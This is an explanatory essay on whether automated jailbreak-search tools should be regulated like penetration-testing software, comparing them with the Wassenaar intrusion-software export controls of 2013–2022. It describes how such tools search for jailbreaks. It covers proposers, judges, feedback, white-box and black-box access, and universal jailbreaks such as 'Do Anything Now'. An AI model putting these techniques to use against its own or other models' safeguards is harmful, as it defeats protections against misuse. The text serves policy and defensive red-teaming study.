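# Should automated jailbreak-search tools be controlled like offensive security software?

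## What is a jailbreak-search tool, and what is it being compared with?

A jailbreak-search tool is a program that automatically searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an AI model to give help its developer has tried to stop it from giving. These models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a virus spread more easily. A jailbreak rewords such a request or embeds it in other text so that the model answers anyway. People found the early jailbreaks by hand, but since 2023 software has increasingly done the searching.

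Someone who wants an answer the model is meant to refuse can use a jailbreak-search tool to get it, and a developer can use the same tool to find the weak spots first. Software for breaking into networks has had both kinds of users for decades, since defenders wrote much of it and criminals use it too. Governments have tried to control some of that software, most notably through export rules on "intrusion software" that a group of exporting states agreed to in 2013. People debating jailbreak-search tools borrow many of their terms from the dispute that followed.

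### Safeguards, and the ways past them

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can put several safeguards between a request and a harmful answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the protections on one of the company's strongest models, illustrates this. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, monitor the exchange as it happens and block whatever they classify as harmful. Access controls limit who can use the model, and the company reviews usage afterwards for patterns of misuse. Anthropic acknowledges that no single layer is a perfect defence and relies on the combination.

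The classifiers are adjustable. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably innocent, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It made this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and as a result some programmers have debugging requests refused. The company can also sell the same model with more or less protection. Mythos 5 is a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and at first it went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same split for the two models' successors in September.

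Open-weight models differ because anyone can download their parameters. A downloaded copy retains its refusal training but lacks the classifiers and monitoring that run on the developer's servers, and the developer cannot repair it.

Jailbreaks vary widely in what they let a user get from a model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws forbidden answers to many different requests. Its example is "Do Anything Now", a passage early ChatGPT users could add to almost any question. A narrow jailbreak works for one or a few prompts. Anthropic adds a lower grade, the minor jailbreak, which gets past the classifier only for requests in its safety margin, where an answer was unlikely to do harm anyway.

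The word "universal" is imprecise. Anthropic applies it to a jailbreak that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, which could be cyberattacks alone. When CNAS grades severity, it distinguishes jailbreaks that work across one domain from those that work across several. So two people who agree on all the facts about a model can still disagree about whether it has a universal jailbreak.

Breadth matters because harmful projects tend to have several stages. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks gives a broad technique a higher score partly because it is more likely to cover every step an attacker needs. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores zero for breadth.

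### The working parts

Nearly every jailbreak-search tool has four parts: something that proposes candidate prompts, the target model, something that scores the target's reply, and a rule for deciding which candidates to keep and build on. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) describes an academic tool from August 2026 in notation that fits most of the others. The user supplies a list of test requests $q_i$, each with a risk category $r_i$. For request $i$, at attempt $t$, the attacker writes a candidate prompt $x_{i,t}$. The target $V$ returns a reply $y_{i,t} = V(x_{i,t})$, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a success. The aim is the highest attack success rate within a fixed number of queries. This tool stores reusable techniques rather than single prompts, and it keeps a new technique if it succeeds on at least one request where everything tried earlier had failed.

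In recent tools, the proposer and the judge are usually language models too. A poor judge can ruin the search, because the tool will build on replies that look harmful but contain nothing useful. Some projects train the judge along with the other models. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), for example, describes a system in which attacker, defender and evaluator learn together, and a majority vote among several experts supplies the evaluator's training labels. The system penalizes the attacker for repetition, because many variants of one trick would teach the defender very little.

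It is the feedback that makes the process a search and distinguishes it from a long list of guesses. At OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, tested how much it contributes. They gave one attacker a number of independent tries against a target, and gave another the same number of tries in sequence, with the results of earlier tries in view. The attacker that could see its earlier results succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of tries. (The task was to make a model break a higher-priority instruction, which is a near relative of jailbreaking.)

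Almost all this literature reports an "attack success rate", but the term has more than one meaning. In that experiment, Wallace and colleagues counted a test case as broken if at least one attempt succeeded. The company's public summary of the same project, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), averages over all attempts in its chart of progress between models. A tool that tried each of 50 requests a hundred times and succeeded once on each would score 100% by the first method and 1% by the second.

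Tools also differ in the access they need to the target model. A white-box tool uses the model's internal parameters to calculate which changes to a prompt will make a forbidden answer more likely. In practice, this requires an open-weight model and the hardware to run it, and no developer monitors the search. A black-box tool uses only the model's replies and refusals, so it can attack a hosted model. It needs an account with the host and often many queries, which the host can see.

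The boundary between white-box and black-box access is not always firm. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues built prompts against open models and found that many also worked on closed chatbots, including ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. White-box access to one model could therefore help an attacker against another. It is less clear how far this still holds, because Wallace and colleagues say that optimisers of this type often need white-box access and many queries, and transfer poorly to new models. They describe their own attacker as having black-box access, but it often receives the probabilities that the target assigned to each fragment of text, as well as the target's reply or refusal.

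Poor feedback used to limit attacks on closed models, because attackers couldn't tell from a flat refusal how close they had come to succeeding. According to CNAS, that changed in February 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, developed a black-box method that derives a usable signal from the target's external responses.

### The tools in use

The academic tools came first. Zou and colleagues, half of them at Carnegie Mellon University, automated the search for jailbreaks, which had taken a lot of manual effort, so that a user could generate a virtually unlimited number of attacks. They told the affected companies before publishing the method and the code. Their work is no longer a practical threat to the chatbots it named, but university groups have followed its example and published successors ever since.

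Open-source testing frameworks package such methods for people who do not write research code. One of the two best known, both from large companies, is Microsoft's *PyRIT*, which the company's AI Red Team builds with outside contributors. It was at version 1.2.1 in early December 2026 and offers a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a programming framework. Microsoft describes its components (prompts, attacks, converters that transform a prompt, targets and scorers) as interchangeable. A scorer may check only whether the target blocked the prompt. The red team has used PyRIT in more than 100 exercises, some of them on Microsoft's Copilot products. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Évaluer*, a third-party software profile, reports about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to the end of September 2026, but automated installations inflate such counts, so the figure does not show how many people use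 it.

NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, is at version 0.18.0 and has more than 190 probes, each of which tests for a particular weakness. Detectors check the replies and evaluators score them. Besides jailbreaks, garak tests for misinformation, leaks of private data and invented facts. Some of its probes are adaptive, while others are fixed. A fixed probe sends prewritten prompts and records what happens, so much of garak is a checklist that does no searching. Anyone drafting a legal definition would have to decide whether a checklist counts. Separating the products would also be awkward because, according to Rubinlake, PyRIT's version 1.0.0 incorporated techniques from garak.

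Companies also sell testing as a service. Gray Swan's *Find Your AI Vulnerabilities Before an Attack* advertises an automated tool named Shade, public competitions, and manual testing by specialists. The company says that Shade draws on attack patterns from more than 1.8 million contest attempts. Kahn (2026) reported in October, in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that the latest round carries $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, co-wrote the 2023 paper with Zou. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a joint study by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its British counterpart, Gray Swan and several leading laboratories.

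Model developers have also been acquiring and building these tools. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, a testing company whose open-source tool, according to OpenAI, is used by more than a quarter of the Fortune 500. OpenAI's most ambitious tool is GPT-Red, a language model it trained specifically to attack other models. Training rewards GPT-Red for causing failures and rewards the defending models for resisting while still finishing their original task, and both sides improve together. Most of the published results concern prompt injection, in which an outsider hides an instruction in a web page or email that the model reads, but the researchers want GPT-Red to find jailbreaks as well. The training run used computing power on the scale of OpenAI's largest runs of that type.

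### Five things a rule could reach

People who talk about controlling "the tool" may mean any of five things, and a rule written for one might not cover the others at all.

- The published method. This is an idea in a paper, and a competent reader can rebuild it. Zou and colleagues called their own techniques straightforward to implement, and thought any dedicated team would have found them eventually.
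- The code. PyRIT and garak are free to download under permissive licences, and copies persist whatever happens to the original. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a November study of how the wording of testers' instructions affects the attacks they produce, simply picked up a public implementation of an older academic tool to refine its test prompts. Its authors described the tool as neither the weakest available nor among the strongest.
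- A trained attacker model. GPT-Red is a file of parameters that took enormous computing power to produce and that one company holds. OpenAI keeps it apart from the models it deploys so that adversaries cannot get at what it has learned, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company will not release it.
- The prompts found. These are short pieces of text, easy to copy and often quick to spoil: Zou and colleagues expected some of theirs to stop working after the companies had seen them. CNAS treats open publication of a technique and open publication of a working prompt as different degrees of spread, since a prompt asks less of whoever picks it up.
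- A hosted service. Here the customer never needs to hold the tool. Microsoft (2025) offers PyRIT's attack strategies inside its Foundry cloud platform, through a service that it calls the AI Red Teaming Agent. The code is the same code that anyone can download, but a cloud service has an operator who can check customers, keep logs and close accounts.

### What the comparison is with

In software security, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the designers meant to prevent, and an exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of it. In a penetration test, a system's owner authorises testers to try to break in and find its weaknesses. Testers usually use an exploit framework so that they don't have to write every exploit from scratch. The framework stores many exploits in a common format, along with routines that run after an exploit succeeds. Metasploit is the standard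 example. H. D. Moore released it in 2003, the security company Rapid7 has owned it since 2009, and its core is free. Both professional testers and intruders use it daily.

Defenders want attack tools partly because a working exploit shows that somebody could get in through a flaw, whereas a scanner reports only that the flaw may be present. That proof tends to settle arguments about what to fix first. Defenders also need attacks to test their repairs. Microsoft, introducing a testing framework that it built on PyRIT, points out that a team responding to an incident has to confirm that its fix holds against variants of the original attack, and it cannot do that without producing the variants. With AI models, unlike ordinary software, successful attacks also become training material. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's output, reasoning that human testers could never supply enough examples.

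The activity can still look harmful from outside. Anthropic classes penetration testing and exploit development as high-risk work that security professionals do every day, and says the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A classifier cannot determine either from a prompt, so for now Fable 5's classifiers aim to block such work for everyone.

The makers of jailbreak tools themselves compare them with offensive security software. NVIDIA tells newcomers that garak does "somewhat similar things" to Metasploit. In this comparison, a weakness in the safeguards corresponds to a vulnerability, a jailbreak to an exploit, and red-teaming (attacking a system with its owner's consent, or for research, to find its weaknesses) to a penetration test. The industry has also begun to borrow methods from software security. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks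 across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, a body that the large AI developers set up, proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks in the style of CVSS, the scoring system for software vulnerabilities.

Garak's fixed probes resemble Metasploit most closely, because Metasploit mostly stores and launches exploits that someone has already found. A tool that generates new prompts and improves them is closer to a fuzzer, a program that feeds software large amounts of malformed input to find what makes it fail.

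### Three kinds of control

Something is dual-use if it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic gives the example of scanning code for vulnerabilities, which the code's owner does as routine maintenance but a thief could do to plan an attack. It also says that all security capabilities are dual-use. If that is right, the label does little to identify which ones need controlling.

The proposals come in three main, overlapping forms. Access restrictions determine who may hold or run a tool. The holder can impose them without any law, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. Under vetted access, the less drastic version, people get the tool after someone checks their identity and purpose. Anthropic's early handling of Mythos 5 worked roughly this way.

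Disclosure norms cover how much detail to publish, how soon, and whom to tell first. Software security settled long ago on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected developer privately and publishes after an agreed period. Zou and colleagues took a similar approach when they notified the companies before publishing. Anthropic now takes reports of jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports of flaws. These norms are mostly voluntary and depend on researchers expecting fair treatment in return.

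Licensing requires people to get government permission before they build, sell, export or use something, and penalises those who go ahead without it. An export control requires a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad or to provide them to a foreign national, including one who lives and works in the country. The rule on foreign nationals greatly affects software teams and online services. When the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to tell users' nationalities in real time.

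## What happened in the fight over intrusion-software controls?

The states that wrote the 2013 controls were targeting companies that sell governments software for taking over a person's phone or computer. Such software can copy passwords and chats, take screenshots, record through the microphone and run commands remotely. Two products became notorious, FinFisher from the Gamma group and a system sold by the Italian company Hacking Team.

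*Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (Anderson, 2015), a filing that five digital-rights and human-rights organisations co-signed, summarises what was known by then about the trade in surveillance technology. After the Arab revolutions of 2011, archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had supplied those governments with surveillance and censorship technology. Bahrain, Ethiopia and Morocco faced accusations of using FinFisher and Hacking Team products against democracy activists, some of whom lived in the United States. Hacking Team's internal documents, leaked in July 2015, showed that its clients included Azerbaijan, Saudi Arabia, Uzbekistan and Sudan, which was under sanctions.

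Campaigners had already tried the courts. A complaint in France led to a judicial inquiry into Amesys, which had allegedly sold a surveillance system to Gaddafi's Libya, and plaintiffs in the United States sued Cisco over equipment it sold to China. It was unclear whether such cases would bring redress. Some campaigners thought export licensing was more promising, because it would let a government examine the buyer before a sale and punish a company that sold without permission.

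France and the United Kingdom took the idea to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (41 at the time) that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. Members revise the lists by consensus each December, and each state writes and enforces its own rules. Ruohonen and Kimppa point out in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) that no member can review or veto another's sales, and that China and Israel are among the important countries outside the group. A Wassenaar control is therefore little more than a shared description of goods, and its effects depend on how each government applies it.

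### What the 2013 text listed

In December 2013 the members added two groups of items. The first, systems for monitoring internet traffic across a whole city or country, drew few complaints. The second concerned intrusion software.

The definition covers a program only if its makers built or altered it specially to escape notice by "monitoring tools" or to get past a device's "protective countermeasures". Monitoring tools include antivirus products and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques that keep code running safely, such as sandboxing, which confines a program so that it cannot affect the rest of the machine. The program must also do at least one of these things:

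- extract data from the device, or modify data on it;
- modify the "standard execution path" of a program so that it will carry out instructions from outside.

Many exploits do the latter. The notes to the definition exclude debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and software for tracking lost equipment.

Having defined intrusion software, the members then left it off the control list. What they listed was the machinery around it:

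- systems, equipment and components specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software (entry 4.A.5);
- software specially designed for the same purposes (4.D.4);
- "technology", which in export law means technical know-how, for developing intrusion software (4.E.1.c).

Supporting entries covered the software and know-how needed to build the listed systems. The Arrangement's general notes exempted most mass-market software and anything in the public domain.

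Controlling the console used to build and run spyware, but not the spyware itself, makes sense if the target is Hacking Team. A police force that bought from such a company got a console that an officer could use to build spyware for a particular person, install it and read the data it sent back. A government that wanted to stop the sale had to control the console. Leaving the spyware off the list also let researchers keep sending each other samples to study.

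A penetration-testing framework does much the same things as the console. It generates an exploit, delivers it to a machine and communicates with whatever the exploit leaves running there. The definition did not depend on who bought the tool or whether the target machine's owner had agreed to its use.

The wording was too narrow in some ways and too broad in others. Ruohonen and Kimppa note that attackers can exploit many flaws, especially in web applications, without making a program run instructions from outside. They also worry that the definition covers firewalls and antivirus products, which extract data too. That reading seems too broad, because the definition also requires a product to evade or defeat protections. But it shows how hard the text was for outsiders to interpret, and most security researchers had never dealt with export law.

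In October 2014, the European Union adopted the list as written, and it took effect at the end of that year. In the United States, a Wassenaar change has no force until the government writes its own rule.

### The American proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, published its draft in the Federal Register on 20 May 2015 as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. The draft copied the Wassenaar definition and entries. The Bureau wrote that the listed systems and software "include network penetration testing products" and that the listed know-how includes proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. *BIS Proposes Significant New Export Controls on Cybersecurity*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, notes that the draft, like the Wassenaar list, did not cover intrusion software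 itself.

The draft would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. US export law normally provides licence exceptions, which let exporters ship without applying for a licence, but the draft removed nearly all of them for these items. It removed the exceptions for mass-market software, trusted allied countries, and encryption products, the last of which many penetration-testing companies relied on. Only exports to the US government, or on its behalf, remained exempt. The Bureau said it expected to issue broad licences to partly make up for the lost exceptions.

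The Bureau would look favourably on applications to sell to most foreign subsidiaries of US companies, to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and to "foreign commercial partners" in certain friendly countries, provided those partners had a contract with the American company. It would judge all other applications case by case, considering human rights among other factors.

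The one large exception was that the Bureau would by default refuse a licence for any item that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". The law firm Wiley Rein explained in *Commerce Department Proposes Expansive New Rule on Cybersecurity Items* (2015) that a rootkit hides programs on a machine and gives its user privileged access, while a zero-day exploit uses a flaw before the vendor knows about it. Applicants would have to explain how their product kept such functions out, and hand over the relevant source code if the Bureau asked.

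The Bureau admitted that it did not know what impact the rule would have. The law did not require it to consult anyone, since export controls count as a foreign-affairs function, but it asked for comments, including on whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research.

### The objections

Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official responsible for export administration, later told Congress that the department had received more than 260 comments on the proposed intrusion-software controls, "virtually all of them negative" (Hall, 2016, *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*).

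Penetration testers objected to the delays that licensing would cause. Iván Arce, a co-founder of the testing company Core Security Technologies, gave the example of an American company that has bought Canvas, a commercial attack framework. News breaks of a serious flaw, and an exploit for it is available to Canvas customers but not to the public. A security administrator at a foreign subsidiary wants to know which of 3,000 devices are vulnerable. Headquarters can apply for a licence to send Canvas to the subsidiary, which Arce expected to take from days to several weeks. Alternatively, it can run the test from the United States, but it would probably have to lower some of the subsidiary's defences to let the traffic in. Meanwhile, attackers are using the flaw. The Bureau confirmed that the draft made no exception for transfers within a company.

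Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, made the most detailed case on behalf of academics in a comment that includes Arce's example (Bratus 2015). Many of his graduate students were foreign nationals, so explaining an unpublished technique to them in the laboratory could count as an export. Companies often let researchers examine a product only under a confidentiality agreement, and his group could not have studied "smart grid" electrical equipment without one. The exemption for published work did not help with research done under such agreements.

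Bratus also listed defensive products that the words "generate" and "communicate with" seemed to cover. Antivirus companies run captured malware in sealed test environments and exchange messages with it to see what it does. Some research tools find flaws automatically and write an exploit for each. Security contests and training courses have people break into deliberately vulnerable programs.

The more general argument behind these examples was that defenders have to protect whole organisations and so depend on automation, which means that controlling tools that automate attacks would hurt them more than it would hurt attackers. This is persuasive about criminals, who would not have applied for licences, but less so about the customers the controls were meant to reach. According to Anderson's filing, surveillance products of the Hacking Team type need continuing vendor support to stay effective.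 A government that depends on a foreign supplier's updates therefore has much more to lose from a licensing system than a criminal with a copy of a free tool.

According to Ruohonen and Kimppa, Google called the rules dangerously broad and vague, and feared a heavy licensing burden on companies that pay outside researchers to report flaws. They also report that by July 2015 FireEye, Synack and other security firms had formed a coalition against the draft, which complained of damage to American firms and to international research. Dean Garfield, who led the Information Technology Industry Council, an industry association, presented the technology companies' case to Congress (Garfield, 2016).

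Civil-society groups wanted the controls narrowed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Human Rights Watch and others filed jointly with Anderson, asking the Bureau to restore the mass-market exemption and to issue broad, long-lasting licences for penetration-testing products for non-government users. They wanted to limit the control on know-how to cases where the recipient was a government or the purpose was military or police work. They also wanted the language on rootkits and zero-days removed. Testing frameworks accept add-on modules, and researchers often announce a new flaw by releasing one, so almost any such framework "supports" zero-days.

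The same groups, however, wanted stricter rules for surveillance vendors than the Bureau had proposed. They objected to favourable treatment for allied governments, and proposed a presumption of refusal for any buyer with a record of abuse. They thought officials should ask how a company advertised its product and whether it sold only to police and intelligence agencies, since products for spy agencies are marketed differently from those for corporate security teams. Ruohonen and Kimppa describe a split in which EFF sided with industry while human-rights groups supported controls. EFF and the human-rights groups did differ in emphasis, but EFF's name is also on this filing, in which the groups said that a properly narrow rule was possible.

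### What the official answers settled

The Bureau tried to calm the dispute with 32 answers to frequently asked questions. They were clearest about exploits. Exporting an exploit, a proof of concept or a malware sample would not need a licence, and neither would exporting information about how to find a flaw, what caused it or how to test for it. But the draft covered unpublished information needed to develop an exploit that would "reliably and predictably defeat protective countermeasures", and instructions for fitting an exploit into a delivery platform.

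Bratus replied that an ordinary research conversation falls on both sides of this line. Researchers who send exploit code usually explain why it works and how to produce more of the same kind, which allows the vendor to repair the underlying fault. A vendor that receives only the code tends to block that one exploit and leave similar ones working. Vendors give low priority to flaws that nobody can exploit reliably, so the research that the draft left uncontrolled was the research they needed least.

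The publication exemption covered technical information if the sender and the vendor understood that it would become public. Information they meant to keep confidential could need a licence, even though confidentiality may be much safer for software that runs power stations or factories, where repairs are slow.

The treatment of zero-days was no clearer. The Bureau said that a zero-day exploit needed no licence by itself, but that a product incorporating one was presumably "offensive by design". Exploit toolkits were covered if they were specially designed to generate intrusion software. Bratus pointed out that a toolkit may be just a folder of exploits with a few simple scripts, in which case the collection would need a licence even though its contents would not. Antivirus products use some of the same techniques as rootkits to monitor what a computer is doing.

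One of the answers concerned jailbreaking in the older sense of removing the manufacturer's restrictions from a phone. Jailbreaking one's own phone did not count as an export, but selling abroad a tool that delivered the exploits could require a licence, unless the tool was publicly available.

### Congress, and the return to Wassenaar

Over a hundred members of Congress signed a letter asking Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, to stop the rule. Two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on 12 January 2016. The transcript opens with an acknowledgement that the controls were meant to keep such tools from repressive governments, so the motive was not really in dispute (House Oversight Committee, 2016). By the end of February the administration had given in. Representative Jim Langevin told the House that the controls "could have been hugely detrimental to our national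 security" (Langevin, 2016, *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*).

Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker confirmed the decision in a letter to industry groups on 1 March. She wrote that the United States had proposed to eliminate the controls on technology for developing intrusion software, in a passage Tim Maurer quoted in remarks published two days later (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). In another passage, quoted by a trade newsletter, she mentioned continuing discussions on the "remaining controls" on tools for command and delivery (Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, 2016). So the government had offered to give up the control on know-how, but the control on the tools was still under discussion. Pritzker added that all 41 members would have to agree and that the outcome was unpredictable. *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* (Lichtenbaum,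 Addis and Hindin, 2019) describes the letter more broadly, as a promise to seek the deletion of all the intrusion-software controls.

The negotiating countries did not reach an agreement in 2016. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who joined the US delegation, described the talks to Pindrop, a security company. She had to explain to the negotiators what their original text covered and what it missed. "We've spent hours arguing over a hyphen," she said. The delegates reworked the language on technology, but between September and December some countries became hesitant, and nobody knew what the next US administration would want. Moussouris returned to this history in 2026, when the United States put export controls on an AI model.

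Pressure from Congress continued under President Trump. In February 2017, seven representatives from both parties urged the new national security adviser, Michael Flynn, to resume the negotiations, according to the industry group BSA (2017).

### The changes of December 2017

The members amended the text in December 2017. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) lists the most important changes.

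The entries for hardware and software used to cover the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software. They now cover its "generation, command and control, or delivery". A sealed environment in which an antivirus company runs malware communicates with the malware but would not usually be said to command it. The narrower phrase therefore addresses several of the examples in Bratus's comment, but not the one about tools that write exploits automatically, because the word "generation" stayed.

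A new note exempts know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a vulnerability, or reporting or analysing it with the people or organisations responsible for fixing it, in order to get it fixed. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with those responsible for dealing with it. Both definitions depend on who receives the information and why, and the 2013 wording included neither criterion.

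Another note excludes software that only provides basic updates and upgrades.

The definition of intrusion software and the basic choice to list platforms and know-how did not change. The exemption for disclosure applied only to know-how, so an attack framework remained on the list even if someone sent it abroad for innocent reasons. Ruohonen and Kimppa call the exemption a line in the sand and think its reach still depends on interpretation. Lichtenbaum and colleagues, all trade lawyers, were more positive, seeing it as a needed safe harbour for researchers and a relief to companies that must respond quickly to break-ins.

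### The later American and European rules

The United States still took nearly four years to act on the new text. The Bureau published an interim rule in October 2021, which took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Mondaq's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity*. The Bureau issued a final version on 26 May, adjusting the details after public comments (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2022)).

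The new rule contained the Wassenaar entries as amended, but the Bureau had reversed its approach to exceptions. In 2015 it had removed nearly all of them. Now it created a broad one, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which permits most exports without an application. Its exclusions depend on a system that sorts countries into lettered groups. Group E contains countries under the strictest embargoes. Group D, which includes China and Russia, contains countries that raise concerns about national security, weapons proliferation or arms embargoes.

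An exporter cannot use ACE in the following situations:

- The destination is in Group E.
- The buyer is a government body of a Group D country, or someone acting for one. There are limited allowances for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.
- The buyer is a private party in a Group D country with a national-security or arms-embargo concern. Here the exception still covers vulnerability disclosure and incident response, as well as sales to subsidiaries of US companies, banks, insurers and medical institutions.
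- The exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's authorisation.

The last condition applies everywhere. Authorisation separates a penetration test from a crime, so the rule depends on what the seller knows about the buyer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) give examples of how the rule applies. A tester who attacks a foreign client's network from a server in the United States, with the client's consent, is not exporting anything, but may need a licence to install the testing tool on the client's network. An American company can train the incident-response staff of a private partner in a Group D country such as China without a licence, but may need one if government officials from that country also attend. Publicly available software and information fall outside the regulations, so the rule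 does not cover a free tool that anyone can download.

Another reason many commercial penetration-testing products fall outside the new entries is that they contain encryption. The older encryption controls take precedence as long as the encryption is usable. This left a loophole until the final rule of May 2022 added the condition about unauthorised use to the exception for encryption products.

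The European Union's revised dual-use regulation, number 2021/821, took effect in September 2021. It kept the Wassenaar list but added a clause for surveillance products that are not on any list. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted "cyber-surveillance" item if the authorities say that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. If the exporter's own checks lead to the same conclusion, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The regulation defines these items as ones designed for covert surveillance of people, so a tool for testing a company's servers would not normally qualify, though it might meet the Wassenaar description. The EU's approach is fairly close to what the rights groups had asked Washington for in 2015.

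### One exploit, three rules

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds an unknown flaw in a router made by a company in Munich. The researcher writes a working exploit and sends it to the company, with an explanation of how to build exploits that reliably get past the router's protections. Neither intends to publish. The researcher might also send an unpublished tool, specially designed to generate and deliver exploits of this type, so the company can test its fix.

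| What the researcher sends | US proposal, 2015 | Wassenaar text, 2017 | US rule, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exploit code | No licence | Not on the list | No licence |
| The unpublished explanation | May need a licence | Exempt as vulnerability disclosure | Exempt as vulnerability disclosure |
| The tool | Licence needed, with refusal likely if it supports zero-days | On the list, so national rules decide | Allowed under ACE |

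The exploit can be exported without a licence in every case, although it is the item that could do immediate damage. Only the treatment of the explanation changes. Under the 2015 draft, the researcher could have applied for a licence, but without a contract would not have qualified for the favourable review given to "foreign commercial partners". The quickest way to avoid needing a licence would have been to agree with the company that the information would become public.

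After 2017, whether the exemption applies depends on who receives the explanation. The company in Munich can repair the router, so sending it the explanation is exempt. The exemption doesn't cover sending the same unpublished document to a friend at a German university who has no part in the repair, but under the 2021 rule ACE would normally cover that transfer because Germany is a friendly destination.

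If the manufacturer is in Beijing, the explanation is still exempt, as long as its purpose is to get the flaw fixed. ACE also covers the tool if the manufacturer is a private company and needs it for the repair. If the manufacturer is acting for the Chinese government, the researcher needs a licence for the tool.

### Evidence of effects

Most of the harms people described in 2015 were predictions about a rule that never took effect in that form, so evidence of the controls' actual effects has to come mainly from countries that adopted the 2013 text at the time.

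The best-known case on the researchers' side is Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in which hackers win prizes for breaking into phones. It was due to take place in Tokyo in November 2015, but Hewlett-Packard, its main sponsor, withdrew that September because its lawyers found it too difficult to move exploits in and out of Japan under the Japanese version of the controls. Exploits themselves were not on the list, but the control on know-how covered the kind of private explanation that contestants have to give the sponsor of how their exploits work. The 2017 exemption seems to deal with the problem, since a contest organiser who passes flaws on to vendors is coordinating their repair. The Bureau's 2022 answers include the organisers of paid bug-reporting programmes among the eligible recipients.

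One lost sponsor is modest evidence for the paralysis that commenters had predicted. But a researcher who decides not to send an email leaves no trace, so the visible cases probably understate the effect. Europe applied the 2013 wording for about four years, but with the general exemption for mass-market software that the American draft had dropped, so its experience is not a clean test of that draft.

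The controls did, however, affect two of the companies that had prompted them. Italy had at first given Hacking Team a general authorisation to export, which suggests that a listing achieves little when the licensing authority is willing to approve exports. In the spring of 2016, after the leak, the Italian government withdrew the authorisation, and the company then had to apply separately for each sale outside the European Union. In Germany, prosecutors investigated the FinFisher companies for selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. The group became insolvent in 2022, and in May 2023 the prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers with exporting without permission. They did not have to prove what the buyer had done with the software, which is much harder to establish from abroad.

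Neither case shows that fewer people came under surveillance. Customers could turn to other suppliers, some of them in countries outside the Arrangement. Anderson conceded in a 2015 filing that export controls would not end the trade, but argued that they would at least make it more visible to governments. In November 2021, the United States used a different instrument against NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company. It named the company on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it.

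The Bureau's figures for the American rule are forecasts. In existing export categories that the rule would affect, it counted 980 shipments in 2020, worth about $39 million. Of these, 120 shipments, worth under $1.9 million, went to countries where ACE would not be available, and the Bureau expected to require applications for them. It had no direct data for the new categories, which include the attack platforms, so it estimated from broader trade statistics. It concluded that the impact would be minimal. These figures suggest a much lighter burden than the 2015 draft would have imposed, but they predate the rule, so they are not evidence of whether it has stopped harmful sales or delayed useful ones.

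## How much do these tools help attackers, and how much do they help defenders?

The debate about jailbreak-search tools can draw on some measurements, most of them from 2026, unlike the dispute over the 2015 draft rule. Nearly all of these measurements come from researchers imitating attackers, so they are better evidence of what attackers could do than of what attackers have done.

### What an attacker gains

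A jailbreak-search tool helps an attacker only to the extent that the attacker would do worse without it. Someone refused by one model can write a jailbreak by hand or copy one from a forum. They can also try another company's model, which may have weaker safeguards, or download an open-weight model, which has no outside classifier checking its answers. A search tool can mainly add access to abilities that a strong, well-defended model has and these alternatives lack. Similarly, according to Ferreira, the Frontier Model Forum's proposed severity rating grades a jailbreak partly by the capability it adds, along with its scope and ease of use.

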